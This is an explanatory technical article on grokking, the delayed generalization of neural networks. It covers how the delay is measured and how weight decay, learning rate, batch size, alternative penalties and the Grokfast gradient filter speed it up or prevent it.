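# Methods for speeding up, provoking or preventing grokking in neural networks

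## What grokking is and how the delay is measured

Grokking is delayed generalization, in which a neural network fits its training data early in training but does well on unseen data only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, named the effect after a verb from Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land* that means to understand thoroughly. They discovered it by accident. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run, and the network, which until then had only memorized its examples, learned to generalize.

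A practitioner would normally have stopped that run before the network generalized, because perfect training accuracy combined with stalled accuracy on unseen data is usually taken as a sign of overfitting. Since 2022 researchers have looked for ways to speed up, provoke or block this late generalization. Reaching it sooner saves computation, and interventions that change the delay also test theories about its cause.

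### One run on modular addition

Most of this research uses a very small task, such as adding two whole numbers from 0 to 96 modulo 97. This means subtracting 97 whenever the sum reaches 97 or more, so 50 + 60 gives 13. The 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible pairs form a complete table. The experimenter picks a fraction of the table at random for training and keeps the rest as the test set. Power and colleagues compare filling in the missing entries to solving a Sudoku. The network receives each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 lies between 4 and 6.

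In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind chatbots, on 40% of this table, or about 3,760 pairs. They used AdamW, a common optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Training accuracy rose from about 1%, the level of blind guessing, to 99% by roughly step 200. Test accuracy reached 99% at about step 3,000, roughly 2,800 steps later.

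The gap can be far longer. In the best-known plot from Power and colleagues, a network trains on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its training accuracy is close to perfect before step 1,000, but its test accuracy doesn't reach that level until near step 1,000,000. They chose the settings for that plot to show how late generalization can begin, and used no weight decay. Their usual configuration was a two-layer transformer trained with AdamW, a weight decay of 1 and a limit of 100,000 steps.

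The delay varies widely even among experiments that use addition modulo 97 and AdamW. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, used the same learning rate and weight decay as Truong and colleagues, but a wider transformer and only 20% of the table for training. The delay between memorizing and generalizing ranged from 30,000 to 76,000 steps across five random seeds (different random starting points). Much of the difference from the 2,800 steps above probably comes from the amount of data. Power and colleagues studied the harder task of composing permutations of five objects. They found that when about 25–30% of the data was used for training, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the two curves tend to rise together, with little or no delay.

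### Timing the delay

The *memorization step* is the first training step at which training accuracy reaches a set level, usually near 100%. The *grokking step* is the first at which test accuracy reaches a set level, 98% or 99% in most papers and 95% in some. The *delay* is the grokking step minus the memorization step. In the run by Truong and colleagues, memorization comes at about step 200 and grokking at about step 3,000, so the delay is about 2,800 steps.

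The delay is the natural number to quote for the phenomenon and a poor one for judging a remedy, because it can shrink in two ways. Here are three runs with invented numbers:

| Run | Memorization step | Grokking step | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 200 | 3,000 | 2,800 |
| Intervention A | 200 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Intervention B | 2,200 | 3,000 | 800 |

Both interventions cut the delay by 2,000 steps. Intervention A makes the network generalize earlier and saves two thirds of the training. Intervention B only slows memorization, and the network takes just as long to generalize as before. The *speed-up* of a method is therefore the grokking step of the baseline run divided by that of the modified run, which gives 3 for A and 1 for B. The *baseline run* is the same network on the same task without the intervention. It counts as *tuned* if the experimenters also searched for good values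 of its ordinary settings, such as learning rate and weight decay. A large speed-up over an untuned baseline may only mean that the baseline had bad settings.

The first crossing can also be misleading, because test accuracy sometimes reaches the level and then falls back. The *sustained grokking step* is the step from which test accuracy stays above the level for the rest of training. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, found that a transformer trained with AdamW first crossed 95% at step 2,388 on average but stayed above it only from step 4,932, a gap large enough to reverse a ranking of optimizers. Some papers use a weaker safeguard. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) requires three consecutive evaluations at 98%, and *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) requires five at 99%. With an evaluation every ten steps, five consecutive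 evaluations span only 40 steps, so this rule excludes brief crossings but would miss a collapse a thousand steps later.

Papers measure grokking differently, so their step counts can rarely be compared directly. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports about 2,900 steps for addition modulo 97, close to the 3,000 of Truong and colleagues, but it counts steps to 90% test accuracy rather than 99% and trains on half the table. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses thresholds of 99% accuracy on the training data and 98% on the test data, and sets any negative delay to zero. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) fits the same S-shaped curve to both accuracies and times each at its halfway point, which avoids choosing a threshold by hand.

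Measuring the delay also requires a rule for runs that never generalize within the budget. Manir and Rupa label them "did not grok" and leave them out of the average. For one two-layer network without attention, four seeds had a mean delay of 72,000 steps, while a fifth memorized but failed to generalize within 400,000. If that seed had generalized at the last step, the mean over all five would have been about 137,000 steps, so the true mean is higher or infinite. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) defines the time to reach a level as infinite when a run never reaches it. Under that convention, the median is still finite as long as most seeds succeed, but a single failed run makes the mean infinite.

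A deeper worry is that accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong, so a smooth improvement in the model's outputs can look like a jump. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, produced grokking curves in purely linear networks and argued that the sharp rise there can be an artefact of the measure. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) makes this point on a task with continuous outputs, where the same run shows grokking or not depending on how close an output must be to count as correct. This is less of a worry for modular arithmetic, where the answer is one of 97 symbols and the delay also appears in the loss on unseen data, a continuous measure of error. In the division run of Power and colleagues, that loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall.

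A late rise in test accuracy does not show when a model learned the feature that generalizes. Gning and Dohmatob study a model with one weak but reliable feature and many noise features. The model quickly fits the training labels using the noise features and learns the reliable feature slowly. Its test accuracy depends on the ratio between the weight on the reliable feature and the size of the noise weights, so a model that has learned the reliable feature can still miss a 95% accuracy target because its noise weights are too large.

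### Gradient descent, weight decay and what the network learns

**Gradient descent and AdamW.** Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss on the training data. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises, and gradient descent moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate. One such update is a step. An epoch is one pass through the training set, so steps and epochs coincide when every step uses all the data (full-batch training). AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, $\hat m$ of the gradient and $\hat v$ of its square, and updates by

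$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, the size of a move depends mostly on how consistent the gradient is and little on how large it is. That matters after memorization, when the loss is close to zero and so are the gradients: AdamW can keep moving weights that plain gradient descent would hardly touch.

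**Weight decay and weight norm.** The factor $(1-\eta\lambda)$ is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, decay alone would halve every weight in about 700 steps. The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures their overall size. The gradient term partly offsets decay, and Truong and colleagues measured a contraction about four times slower than decay alone would give. At these settings the norm was near 109 at memorization and near 50 when test accuracy passed one half. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, offer a reason why the norm might matter. The training loss plotted against the norm is L-shaped, low at every norm above some value, while the test loss is U-shaped, low only in a middle band. A network with large weights can therefore fit its training data while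 its norm is above the band, and has to shrink before it generalizes. It is less clear whether decay is necessary. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, saw no grokking on modular addition without weight decay or some other regularization (any pressure toward simpler solutions), yet the million-step division run had no weight decay, and Gning and Dohmatob prove that their model can grok without it.

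A neural network cannot compute with symbols directly, so its first layer assigns each symbol a learned vector, called its embedding. In the transformers described here, each of the 97 symbols gets a vector of 128 or 512 numbers. These vectors start out random, so any order among the symbols has to emerge in training. When Power and colleagues plotted the matching vectors from the output layer of a network that had learned modular addition, the vectors formed a ring.

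**The Fourier solution.** Nanda and colleagues worked out what that ring is for, in a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. For a few whole numbers $k$, called frequencies, the embedding of $a$ holds $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, where $p$ is the modulus. This places $a$ on a circle at the angle $\alpha = w_k a$, and $b$ at the angle $\beta = w_k b$. The middle layers then add the two angles by the school identities

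$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

and the output layer gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct answer. One frequency separates the candidates badly: with $p = 97$ there is always a wrong answer that scores 0.998. Summing over several frequencies fixes this, because a near miss at one frequency is usually far off at another. The network used five. Deleting any of them from its output raised the loss sharply, while deleting all the others lowered it by 70%.

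*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes in reviewing this work that the number of frequencies varies with the architecture and settings. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how the solution developed during training. The network memorized the training data in the first 1,400 epochs, then built the Fourier mechanism between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 while the test loss stayed flat. The test loss dropped only after that, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorized answers. So on this task, the network spends most of the delay building the mechanism, and the accuracy curve does not show this progress.

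**Lazy training and feature learning.** *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains that in lazy training, a network can fit its data while its weights barely move from their starting values. Its internal features stay almost unchanged, and the network behaves like a linear model on top of them. In feature learning, the internal features change to suit the task. Which of the two happens depends on the scale of the starting weights, the learning rate and the width of the network. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* explains the delay as a transition from lazy training to feature learning, in which the network first fits the training set with its initial features and generalizes once it has learned better ones.

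### Where one can intervene

| Place | What the experimenter changes | What the change acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | Weight decay, learning rate, batch size | How fast the weights move and shrink |
| Gradient | Amplify the part that changes little from step to step, or make the update equally large in every direction | Which changes to the weights happen first |
| Starting weights | Their overall scale, or embeddings copied from another network | The distance to a solution that generalizes |
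| Representations | Penalties or constraints on the internal features | How soon useful features form |
| Data | How many training pairs, and which ones | How well memorizing alone can fit the data |

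## Tuning weight decay, learning rate and batch size

Anyone who wants a network to generalize sooner should start by tuning weight decay, learning rate and batch size. These settings are easy to change, and weight decay alone can change the number of training steps before grokking by a factor of six or more. Tuning them also provides a baseline for judging every other method.

### The weight-decay clock

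If the gradients after memorization are small enough to neglect, all that remains of an AdamW step is the decay factor $(1-\eta\lambda)$. After $t$ steps the weight norm is then $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ times what it was. Setting this factor to one half and solving for $t$ gives the halving time:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\eta\lambda)} \approx \frac{0.69}{\eta\lambda}$$

At $\eta = 0.001$, weight decay alone takes about 690 steps to halve the weights for $\lambda = 1$ and about 69,000 for $\lambda = 0.01$. Shrinking them by a factor $r$ takes $\ln r/(\eta\lambda)$ steps.

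The effect of weight decay over a fixed number of training steps therefore depends heavily on the settings. At this learning rate, 15,000 steps amount to almost 22 halvings with $\lambda = 1$, but only about a fifth of one with $\lambda = 0.01$. If a network's weights have to shrink before it can generalize, the second run has made very little progress toward generalizing.

The weight decay timescale is usually a minimum, because gradients don't stay negligible. As the weights shrink, the network becomes less confident in its memorized answers, so the loss rises and the gradient counteracts the decay. In the usual implementation of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the decay term also passes through the momentum average, so a momentum of 0.9 makes decay act about ten times faster than the formula implies.

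### A proof for ridge regression

Ridge regression fits a linear model while penalizing the squared size of its weights, which is the same as weight decay under plain gradient descent. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking occurs in this setting and bounded how long it takes.

Their model has $m$ weights, one per input feature, and learns from $n$ examples, with $m$ larger than $n$. A true weight vector $\theta^*$ generates the labels. The model's weights start as random numbers with variance $\nu^2$.

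The gradient of the training error is a weighted sum of the $n$ training inputs, so it can move the weights only in the directions that those inputs span. At least $m-n$ directions are left over, and there only weight decay acts. Calling that part of the weights $\theta_\perp$, we get the clock exactly:

$$\theta_\perp^{(t)} = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,\theta_\perp^{(0)}$$

The leftover random weights don't affect the model's predictions on the training examples, which have no component in the directions of those weights. New inputs usually do, so the weights add noise to the predictions on them until weight decay removes it.

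The theorem describes three stages. The training error falls below a small level $\epsilon$ by some step $t_1$. The test error stays above a level $c$ until a later step $t_2$. Eventually the test error falls below $\epsilon$ too, provided there are enough examples. The bounds are

$$t_1 \le \frac{n}{2\eta\mu}\,\ln\frac{6b^2\|\theta^{(0)}\|^2}{\epsilon} \qquad\qquad t_2 \ge \frac{1}{4\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{(m-n)\,\nu^2}{2\left(\sqrt{c/s}+\|\theta^*\|\right)^2}$$

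Here $b$ is the greatest length of an input's feature vector. The number $\mu$ measures how strongly the training data pin down the weakest of the directions they span, and $s$ measures how much inputs in general vary along their least variable direction. (Formally, $\mu$ and $s$ are the smallest positive eigenvalue of the training inputs' Gram matrix and the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance.)

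Weight decay appears only in the second bound. Halving $\lambda$ doubles the guaranteed wait for generalization without changing the bound on memorization, so a small enough $\lambda$ can make the delay arbitrarily long. The learning rate appears in both bounds, so raising it makes both memorization and generalization happen proportionally sooner. Larger initial weights delay both, but only logarithmically. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, using fewer training examples also lengthened the delay, because the model memorized sooner.

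Their default experiment used 100 examples, 1,000 features, $\eta = 1$, $\lambda = 0.0001$ and an error threshold of 0.01. With these settings, a sharper version of the bounds for Gaussian features puts memorization before about step 1,500 and generalization after about step 12,000. Ten times as much weight decay lowers the generalization bound to about step 1,200, so the theorem no longer guarantees any delay.

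That experiment is less impressive than the theorem. With the feature scaling it used, a model that always predicted zero would have a test error of 0.001, well under the threshold, so generalizing required little more than letting the random starting weights decay. The test on a two-layer neural network has the same limitation. Its timings changed with the settings much as in the linear model, but the function to learn was zero everywhere. The proof establishes that slow decay of the starting weights is enough to produce a grokking curve. A network doing modular addition also has to learn features, whereas the features in ridge regression are fixed.

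### Does the clock govern transformers?

The group behind *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* had earlier proposed a similar formula for neural networks. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, start from the idea that a memorizing solution has large weights and a generalizing one small weights, and that the delay is the time decay needs to get from one to the other. With $V$ for the squared weight norm, the law is

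$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{post}}}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor" and $\gamma$ is the rate at which the optimizer shrinks the norm, of the order of $\eta\lambda$.

The derivation assumes that the network behaves almost like a linear model near the solutions that fit the training data, and that the training gradient vanishes on those solutions. It also assumes that the memorizing solution has the larger norm and that the optimizer reaches it before weight decay shrinks the weights. The sufficient condition for near-linearity requires a width well above 2,000, but the transformers in the experiments had a width of 128. Truong and colleagues argue that the good fit of the norm curves makes up for this.

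In ten runs on addition modulo 97, with half the table used for training, the squared norm fell almost perfectly exponentially after memorization, at a rate of 0.0014 per step. The paper compares this with $\eta\lambda = 0.001$ and concludes that AdamW speeds up the contraction by 41%. But decay alone shrinks the *squared* norm at about $2\eta\lambda$, or 0.002 per step, so the measured contraction was about 30% slower than pure decay. The predicted delay averaged 1,251 steps, and the observed delay averaged 1,000.

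Changing the weight decay is a harder test. The table compares their sweep with one by Manir and Rupa, who trained a wider transformer on only 20% of the addition table. Both sweeps used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001.

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Truong and colleagues: mean grokking step (10 seeds) | Manir and Rupa: mean delay (3 seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None within 15,000 steps | None within 400,000 steps |
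| 0.1 | 12,700 | 202,667 |
| 0.3 | 4,900 | not run |
| 0.5 | 3,150 | 35,333 |
| 1 | 2,100 | 44,000 |
| 2 | 43,667 (3 seeds of 10) | 65,333 |
| 5 | None | 24,000 |

The results in the left column between $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$ support the idea that weight decay sets the pace of grokking. With ten times more decay, the network generalized six times faster. The delay between memorization and generalization fell by a larger factor, from roughly 12,000 steps to 1,000, but part of that drop saved no training because it came from the network memorizing about twice as late.

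The failure to grok at $\lambda = 0.01$ is weak evidence that weight decay this small prevents grokking. Truong and colleagues describe this as a regime without grokking, in which regularization is too weak to create a norm gap. But they stopped those runs after 15,000 steps, when the squared norm had fallen from 14,686 to 11,877, close to what decay alone would have done. Extrapolating from $\lambda = 0.1$ suggests that grokking would take over 100,000 steps.

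A low learning rate evidently hinders grokking in other ways besides slowing the weight decay. If only the product $\eta\lambda$ mattered, cutting $\eta$ twentyfold from 0.002 to 0.0001 should lengthen training about twentyfold. Instead, the mean grokking step rose from 840 to 100,350, a factor of about 120, and one seed in five never generalized. The paper reports an $R^2$ of 0.92 for a straight-line fit against $1/\eta$, but that line gives a negative grokking step for the fastest runs.

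The delays in the right column are even harder to predict from the halving time. At $\lambda = 1$, the mean delay of 44,000 steps is more than 60 halving times. In a single run for which Manir and Rupa logged the norm, the root-mean-square weight fell from 0.126 at the start to 0.025 when the network generalized. Decay alone would have done that in 1,600 steps, but the run took about 60,000. With so little training data, something other than the speed of decay was delaying generalization.

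### Depth, architecture and activation

The clearest evidence in a neural network that the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay comes from the other half of the same study. Manir and Rupa trained a four-layer network without attention, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.03. At weight decays of 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001, the mean delays were 220,000, 45,333 and 25,333 steps. The product of delay and decay is therefore nearly constant, at 22, 23 and 25. At a decay of 0.00001, no seed generalized within 400,000 steps, but the same relationship predicts a delay of more than two million.

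The favourable range of weight decay ends abruptly just above the best value. At 0.002, twice that value, the network failed to fit even the training set within 60,000 steps on any of the three seeds.

This cliff probably explains some of the study's other results. The paper reports that depth has a non-monotonic effect: two-layer networks usually grok, four-layer networks never do, and eight-layer networks recover with the help of residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. But the failing four-layer networks were 256 units wide, with a weight decay of 0.002. Four-layer networks with 512 units, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a higher learning rate generalized on all five seeds without residual connections, so depth alone can't explain the failures.

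The comparison of activation functions (the nonlinear step inside each layer) reverses in the same way:

| Activation | Width 256, decay 0.002, learning rate 0.01 | Width 512, decay 0.0005, learning rate 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 seeds | 5 of 5, mean delay 45,600 |
| ReLU | 2 of 5, mean delay 266,000 | 5 of 5, mean delay 196,800 |
| Tanh | 3 of 5, mean delay 242,667 | 2 of 5, mean delay 188,000 |

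GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, was the worst choice in one setting and over four times faster than ReLU in the other. Manir and Rupa attribute the reversal to whether GELU networks can still memorize under the weight decay used. They also found that networks of the same width generalized at about the same weight norm regardless of activation. In single runs at equal decay, GELU reached that norm after 54,000 steps and ReLU after 180,000. So even where a norm threshold looks plausible, $\eta\lambda$ doesn't determine how long a network takes to reach it.

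The abstract reports that the delay differs by a factor of 1.11 between transformers and networks without attention, but the body of the paper replaces this with 1.90, measured with each architecture at its own best weight decay. I would not rely much on either figure, because the transformer's apparent optimum was mostly luck. A decay of 5.0 won on three seeds with a mean delay of 24,000 steps, but when the experimenters repeated it with five seeds, the mean was 50,800, the same as they had found for $\lambda = 1$ in an earlier five-seed comparison.

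### Penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights

Weight decay favours solutions with small weights, but experimenters can use other penalties to favour other properties. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) studied two in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*. The $\ell_1$ penalty adds the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the loss, which favours sparse solutions, where many weights are exactly zero. The nuclear norm penalty adds the sum of a weight matrix's singular values, which favours low-rank matrices, which can be built from a few patterns of rows and columns.

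To use either, one minimizes the training loss plus $\beta$ times the penalty, for a small positive $\beta$. For a broad class of penalties, their main theorem describes two phases of training. While the data gradient outweighs the penalty, the network fits the training data and its weights stay close to their starting point. Once that gradient has faded, the penalty moves the network toward a low-penalty solution, in a number of steps proportional to $1/(\eta\beta)$. Grokking occurs if that solution also generalizes.

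These penalties also set a timescale, but through a different mechanism. Weight decay shrinks a weight by a constant factor at each step, so the weight never quite reaches zero. The $\ell_1$ penalty subtracts a fixed amount $\eta\beta$ from the weight's size at each step, so a superfluous weight of 0.1 with $\eta\beta = 10^{-6}$ takes about 100,000 steps to disappear.

Notsawo and colleagues used that value of $\eta\beta$ in a problem with 30 measurements and 100 unknown numbers, only five of them nonzero. With the $\ell_1$ penalty, the model fitted the measurements early and found the right five numbers much later. With weight decay alone, it never found them. Decay shrank every number but made none of them zero, and the model settled on a wrong solution that fitted the measurements using many nonzero numbers. The error on unseen data still dropped suddenly along the way, which the paper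 calls "grokking without understanding". A late drop in test loss is therefore poor evidence of success unless the final loss is also low.

On modular addition, where all three penalties work, strengthening any of them or raising the learning rate shortened the delay. With the $\ell_1$ penalty and no weight decay, the ordinary weight norm rose while the network generalized. The norm-separation law is therefore limited to training driven by weight decay, and the weight norm is an unreliable measure of progress under any other regularizer.

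In the sparse problem, the final error grew in proportion to $\eta\beta$, so a strong penalty speeds up convergence but gives a less accurate solution. The nuclear norm also takes more computation per step, since its gradient normally requires the singular values and vectors of each penalized matrix. For modular arithmetic, I see no reason in these results to prefer either penalty to a tuned weight decay. They are worth using when there is some reason to expect a sparse or low-rank solution.

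There is little evidence on how dropout, the remaining standard regularizer, affects grokking. Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal activations to zero at each training step. Power and colleagues compared it with other settings on permutations, where weight decay helped most. Manir and Rupa left it out of their transformer. Dropout doesn't shrink the weights at a set rate, so the clock can't be used to choose how much of it to apply.

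### Raising the learning rate again during training

A step of a given size rotates a small weight vector more than a large one. With optimizers like AdamW, how fast a network changes its features therefore depends more on the ratio of the learning rate to the weight norm, $\eta/\|\theta\|$, than on $\eta$ itself. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) propose in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that this ratio, called the *effective learning rate*, drives grokking. If so, weight decay helps by shrinking the weights, which raises the ratio, and raising the learning rate could give the same benefit directly.

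They trained a one-block transformer on addition modulo 117 with 20% of the table. To keep the effective learning rate under control, they rescaled each weight matrix back to its initial norm:

$$W \leftarrow W\,\frac{\|W_0\|}{\|W\|}$$

With the norm held this way, the learning rate schedule alone sets the size of the relative updates. The researchers first trained at a rate too low for generalization, then switched to a schedule that rises to a peak and gradually falls, which they call *re-warming*. A peak of 0.01 produced generalization even after several hundred thousand steps without it, while a peak of 0.001 did not.

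A network that has memorized for a very long time can therefore still be made to generalize, so re-warming may be worth trying before restarting a stalled run from scratch. It is unclear how much time this saves, because Lyle and colleagues don't report a speed-up over a tuned constant learning rate. Their recipe also depended on the architecture. When they added layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, a high effective learning rate was no longer enough. The attention layer received inputs so large that it became hard to train, and they also had to apply weight decay to the normalization layers' scale parameters.

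As part of their method, Lyle and colleagues lower the learning rate once the network generalizes, because high rates let it replace its features but also keep disturbing the good ones. With this schedule, the network kept perfect test accuracy to the end of a million steps.

### Batch size

Many grokking experiments use full-batch training. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, tested what happens with mini-batches, where each update uses only part of the training set. Their task was composing permutations of five objects, with 40% of the 14,400 pairs for training, and they held the weight decay at 1. With mini-batches, one epoch contained twelve updates. These are the medians:

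| Training with AdamW | Memorization step | Grokking step | Delay | Grokking epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch (20 seeds) | 390 | 64,050 | 63,660 | 64,050 |
| Mini-batch (5 seeds) | 15,200 | 19,300 | 4,100 | 1,608 |

The delay between memorization and generalization almost vanished, partly because the network generalized about 45,000 steps earlier and partly because it memorized about 15,000 steps later. Only the earlier generalization is a real gain. The network generalized 3.3 times faster than the full-batch baseline when measured in steps, and about 40 times faster when measured in epochs, because each epoch contains twelve updates instead of one. The epoch figure is the right one if training time depends on how many examples the network processes. On a GPU that can handle the whole training set at once, a full-batch step may take hardly longer than a small one, so the speed-up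 in time would be closer to 3.3.

Weight decay acts once per update, so the number of updates accounts for the factor of twelve. Random noise in the gradient probably explains little of the remaining factor of 3.3, because when Jeong and colleagues raised the power of that noise a hundredfold, the delay changed by a factor of only 1.10. They describe the delay as a ratio between the speed of memorizing and the speed of finding features that generalize, and mini-batches changed both speeds.

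Batch size may also explain some of the difference between the two columns of the weight-decay table. Truong and colleagues used batches of 512, or about nine updates per epoch, while Manir and Rupa used full batches. The two studies also differ in width and in the amount of training data, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes.

### Recognizing excess and choosing a baseline

The first sign of too much weight decay is low training accuracy, which never reached 99% in the four-layer networks just past the cliff. In an extreme case, Truong and colleagues used SGD with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, values that work well with AdamW, and decay drove the weights almost to zero before the network had learned anything. AdamW rescales small gradients and can therefore learn under much stronger decay, so values of $\lambda$ don't carry over between the two optimizers.

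Too much weight decay can also have a milder effect. At $\lambda = 2$, the small transformers of Truong and colleagues memorized at a squared norm of about 600, compared with 2,648 at $\lambda = 1$, and the few that generalized took over 40,000 steps. Someone looking only at test accuracy might mistake this for too little decay and add more. The two cases can be distinguished by the weight norm, which is large and still falling when decay is too low, but small and flat when it is too high.

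When the learning rate or penalty is too high, accuracy tends to jump around or settle below its best level. In the sparse problem of Notsawo and colleagues, large values of $\beta$ made the model either plateau at a poor answer or oscillate so much that it couldn't fit the data. The usual remedy for jumping accuracy is to lower the learning rate after the network generalizes. The sustained grokking step is worth checking as well as the first crossing.

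To get a fair baseline, one would raise $\lambda$ by factors of two or three until the network stops fitting its training set, then lower it again. The learning rate needs its own sweep because $\eta\lambda$ doesn't capture its whole effect, and the batch size needs one too. Each run at low decay has to last many halving times before a failure to grok is informative. The best settings need to be rerun with new seeds, preferably more than five, since the transformer that looked twice as fast at $\lambda = 5$ lost its whole advantage when the experimenters ran it again.

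## Amplifying the slow part of the gradient

Another group of methods changes the gradient before the optimizer uses it. The best known is Grokfast, a filter that takes only a few lines of code. In *Grokfast*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024) used it to make a small transformer generalize 50 times sooner than a baseline without weight decay. Against baselines with a little weight decay, the speedup is usually a factor of three or less, and on some tasks it disappears.

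### How the filter works

The gradient of a single weight, recorded at every training step, forms a series of numbers over time, like an audio signal. Part of it changes slowly over hundreds of steps, and part jumps from one mini-batch to the next. Lee and colleagues guessed that the fast part drives memorization and the slow part drives generalization, since test accuracy changes so much later than training accuracy. If so, amplifying the slow part should make the model generalize sooner.

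Lee and colleagues' first version, Grokfast-MA, stores the last $w$ gradients of every weight. At each step it averages them, multiplies the average by a factor $\lambda_g$ and adds the result to the current gradient. (The paper calls this factor $\lambda$; the subscript here distinguishes it from weight decay.) Of the 28 combinations they tried on modular multiplication, $w = 100$ and $\lambda_g = 5$ worked best.

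The second version, Grokfast-EMA, replaces the stored gradients with one exponential moving average $\mu$:

$$\mu_t = \alpha\,\mu_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,g_t \qquad\qquad \hat g_t = g_t + \lambda_g\,\mu_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the ordinary gradient and $\hat g_t$ is the one that the optimizer receives. In a training loop, the filter goes between computing the gradient and calling the optimizer:

```
mu = none
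for each batch:
    g = gradient of the training loss
    if mu is none: mu = g
    mu = alpha * mu + (1 - alpha) * g
    optimizer_step(g + lambda_g * mu)
```

The paper's pseudocode starts $\mu$ at the initial weights, which looks like a mistake. The published code starts it at the first gradient, as above.

The code's default settings are $\alpha = 0.98$ and $\lambda_g = 2$. Two extreme cases show what they do:

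- If the gradient is constant, $\mu$ settles at the same value, so $\hat g = g + 2g = 3g$. The filter triples it.
- If the gradient flips sign at every step, the contributions to $\mu$ nearly cancel. It settles at $(1-\alpha)/(1+\alpha) = 0.02/1.98$, or about 1%, of the current gradient. The filter therefore multiplies the gradient by only about 1.02.

Between these extremes, the filter multiplies a gradient by about 2.9 if it oscillates once every 1,000 steps, and by about 1.3 if it oscillates once every 100 steps.

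The window needs much more memory and time than the exponential average. The transformer had about 423,000 parameters, so one copy of its gradient takes about 1.7 megabytes and a window of 100 takes about 170. Measured memory use rose from 290 to 458 megabytes with the window, but only to 294 with the exponential average. The window also made each step about 2.4 times slower, while the exponential average added no measurable time. For a network with a billion parameters, a window of 100 gradients would take about 400 gigabytes at the same precision, so only the exponential average is practical at that size.

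Lee and colleagues recommend wide ranges, with $\lambda_g$ between 0.1 and 5 and $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 0.99. At the lower end of both, the filter averages over about five steps and amplifies no part of the gradient by more than 10%.

### How it differs from momentum

Momentum also keeps a running average of past gradients, but uses the average in place of the current gradient. Grokfast adds the average to the current gradient and passes the sum to the optimizer, which may then apply its own momentum. Lee and colleagues compare this to Nesterov's variant of momentum, which also combines the current gradient with a running average.

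They also prove that, for any linear optimizer, filtering the gradients has exactly the same effect as filtering the weight updates. An optimizer is linear if its updates are fixed weighted sums of past gradients, as in stochastic gradient descent with or without momentum. With such an optimizer, tripling the slow part of the gradient triples the slow part of the weight updates.

The experiments, however, use Adam and AdamW, which aren't linear because they divide by the recent size of the gradient. As Kingma and Ba note in *Adam* (2014), multiplying all gradients by a constant therefore leaves the update unchanged. A weight with a constant gradient gets the same update with or without Grokfast.

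The filter can still change the balance between the slow and fast parts of one weight's gradient. Suppose the gradient is a steady part $s$ plus independent noise of typical size $\sigma$. On average, Adam moves the weight per step by roughly

$$\eta\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}} \quad\text{without the filter, and}\quad \eta\,\frac{3s}{\sqrt{9s^2+(1.06\,\sigma)^2}} \quad\text{with it.}$$

The noise grows by only 6% because most of it averages out. If the steady part dominates, both expressions are close to $\eta$ and the filter has almost no effect. If the noise dominates, the second expression is about 2.8 times the first. So with Adam, Grokfast acts much like a higher learning rate for weights whose gradients are mostly noise. A baseline with a higher learning rate would be a natural control, but Lee and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.001 on their main task.

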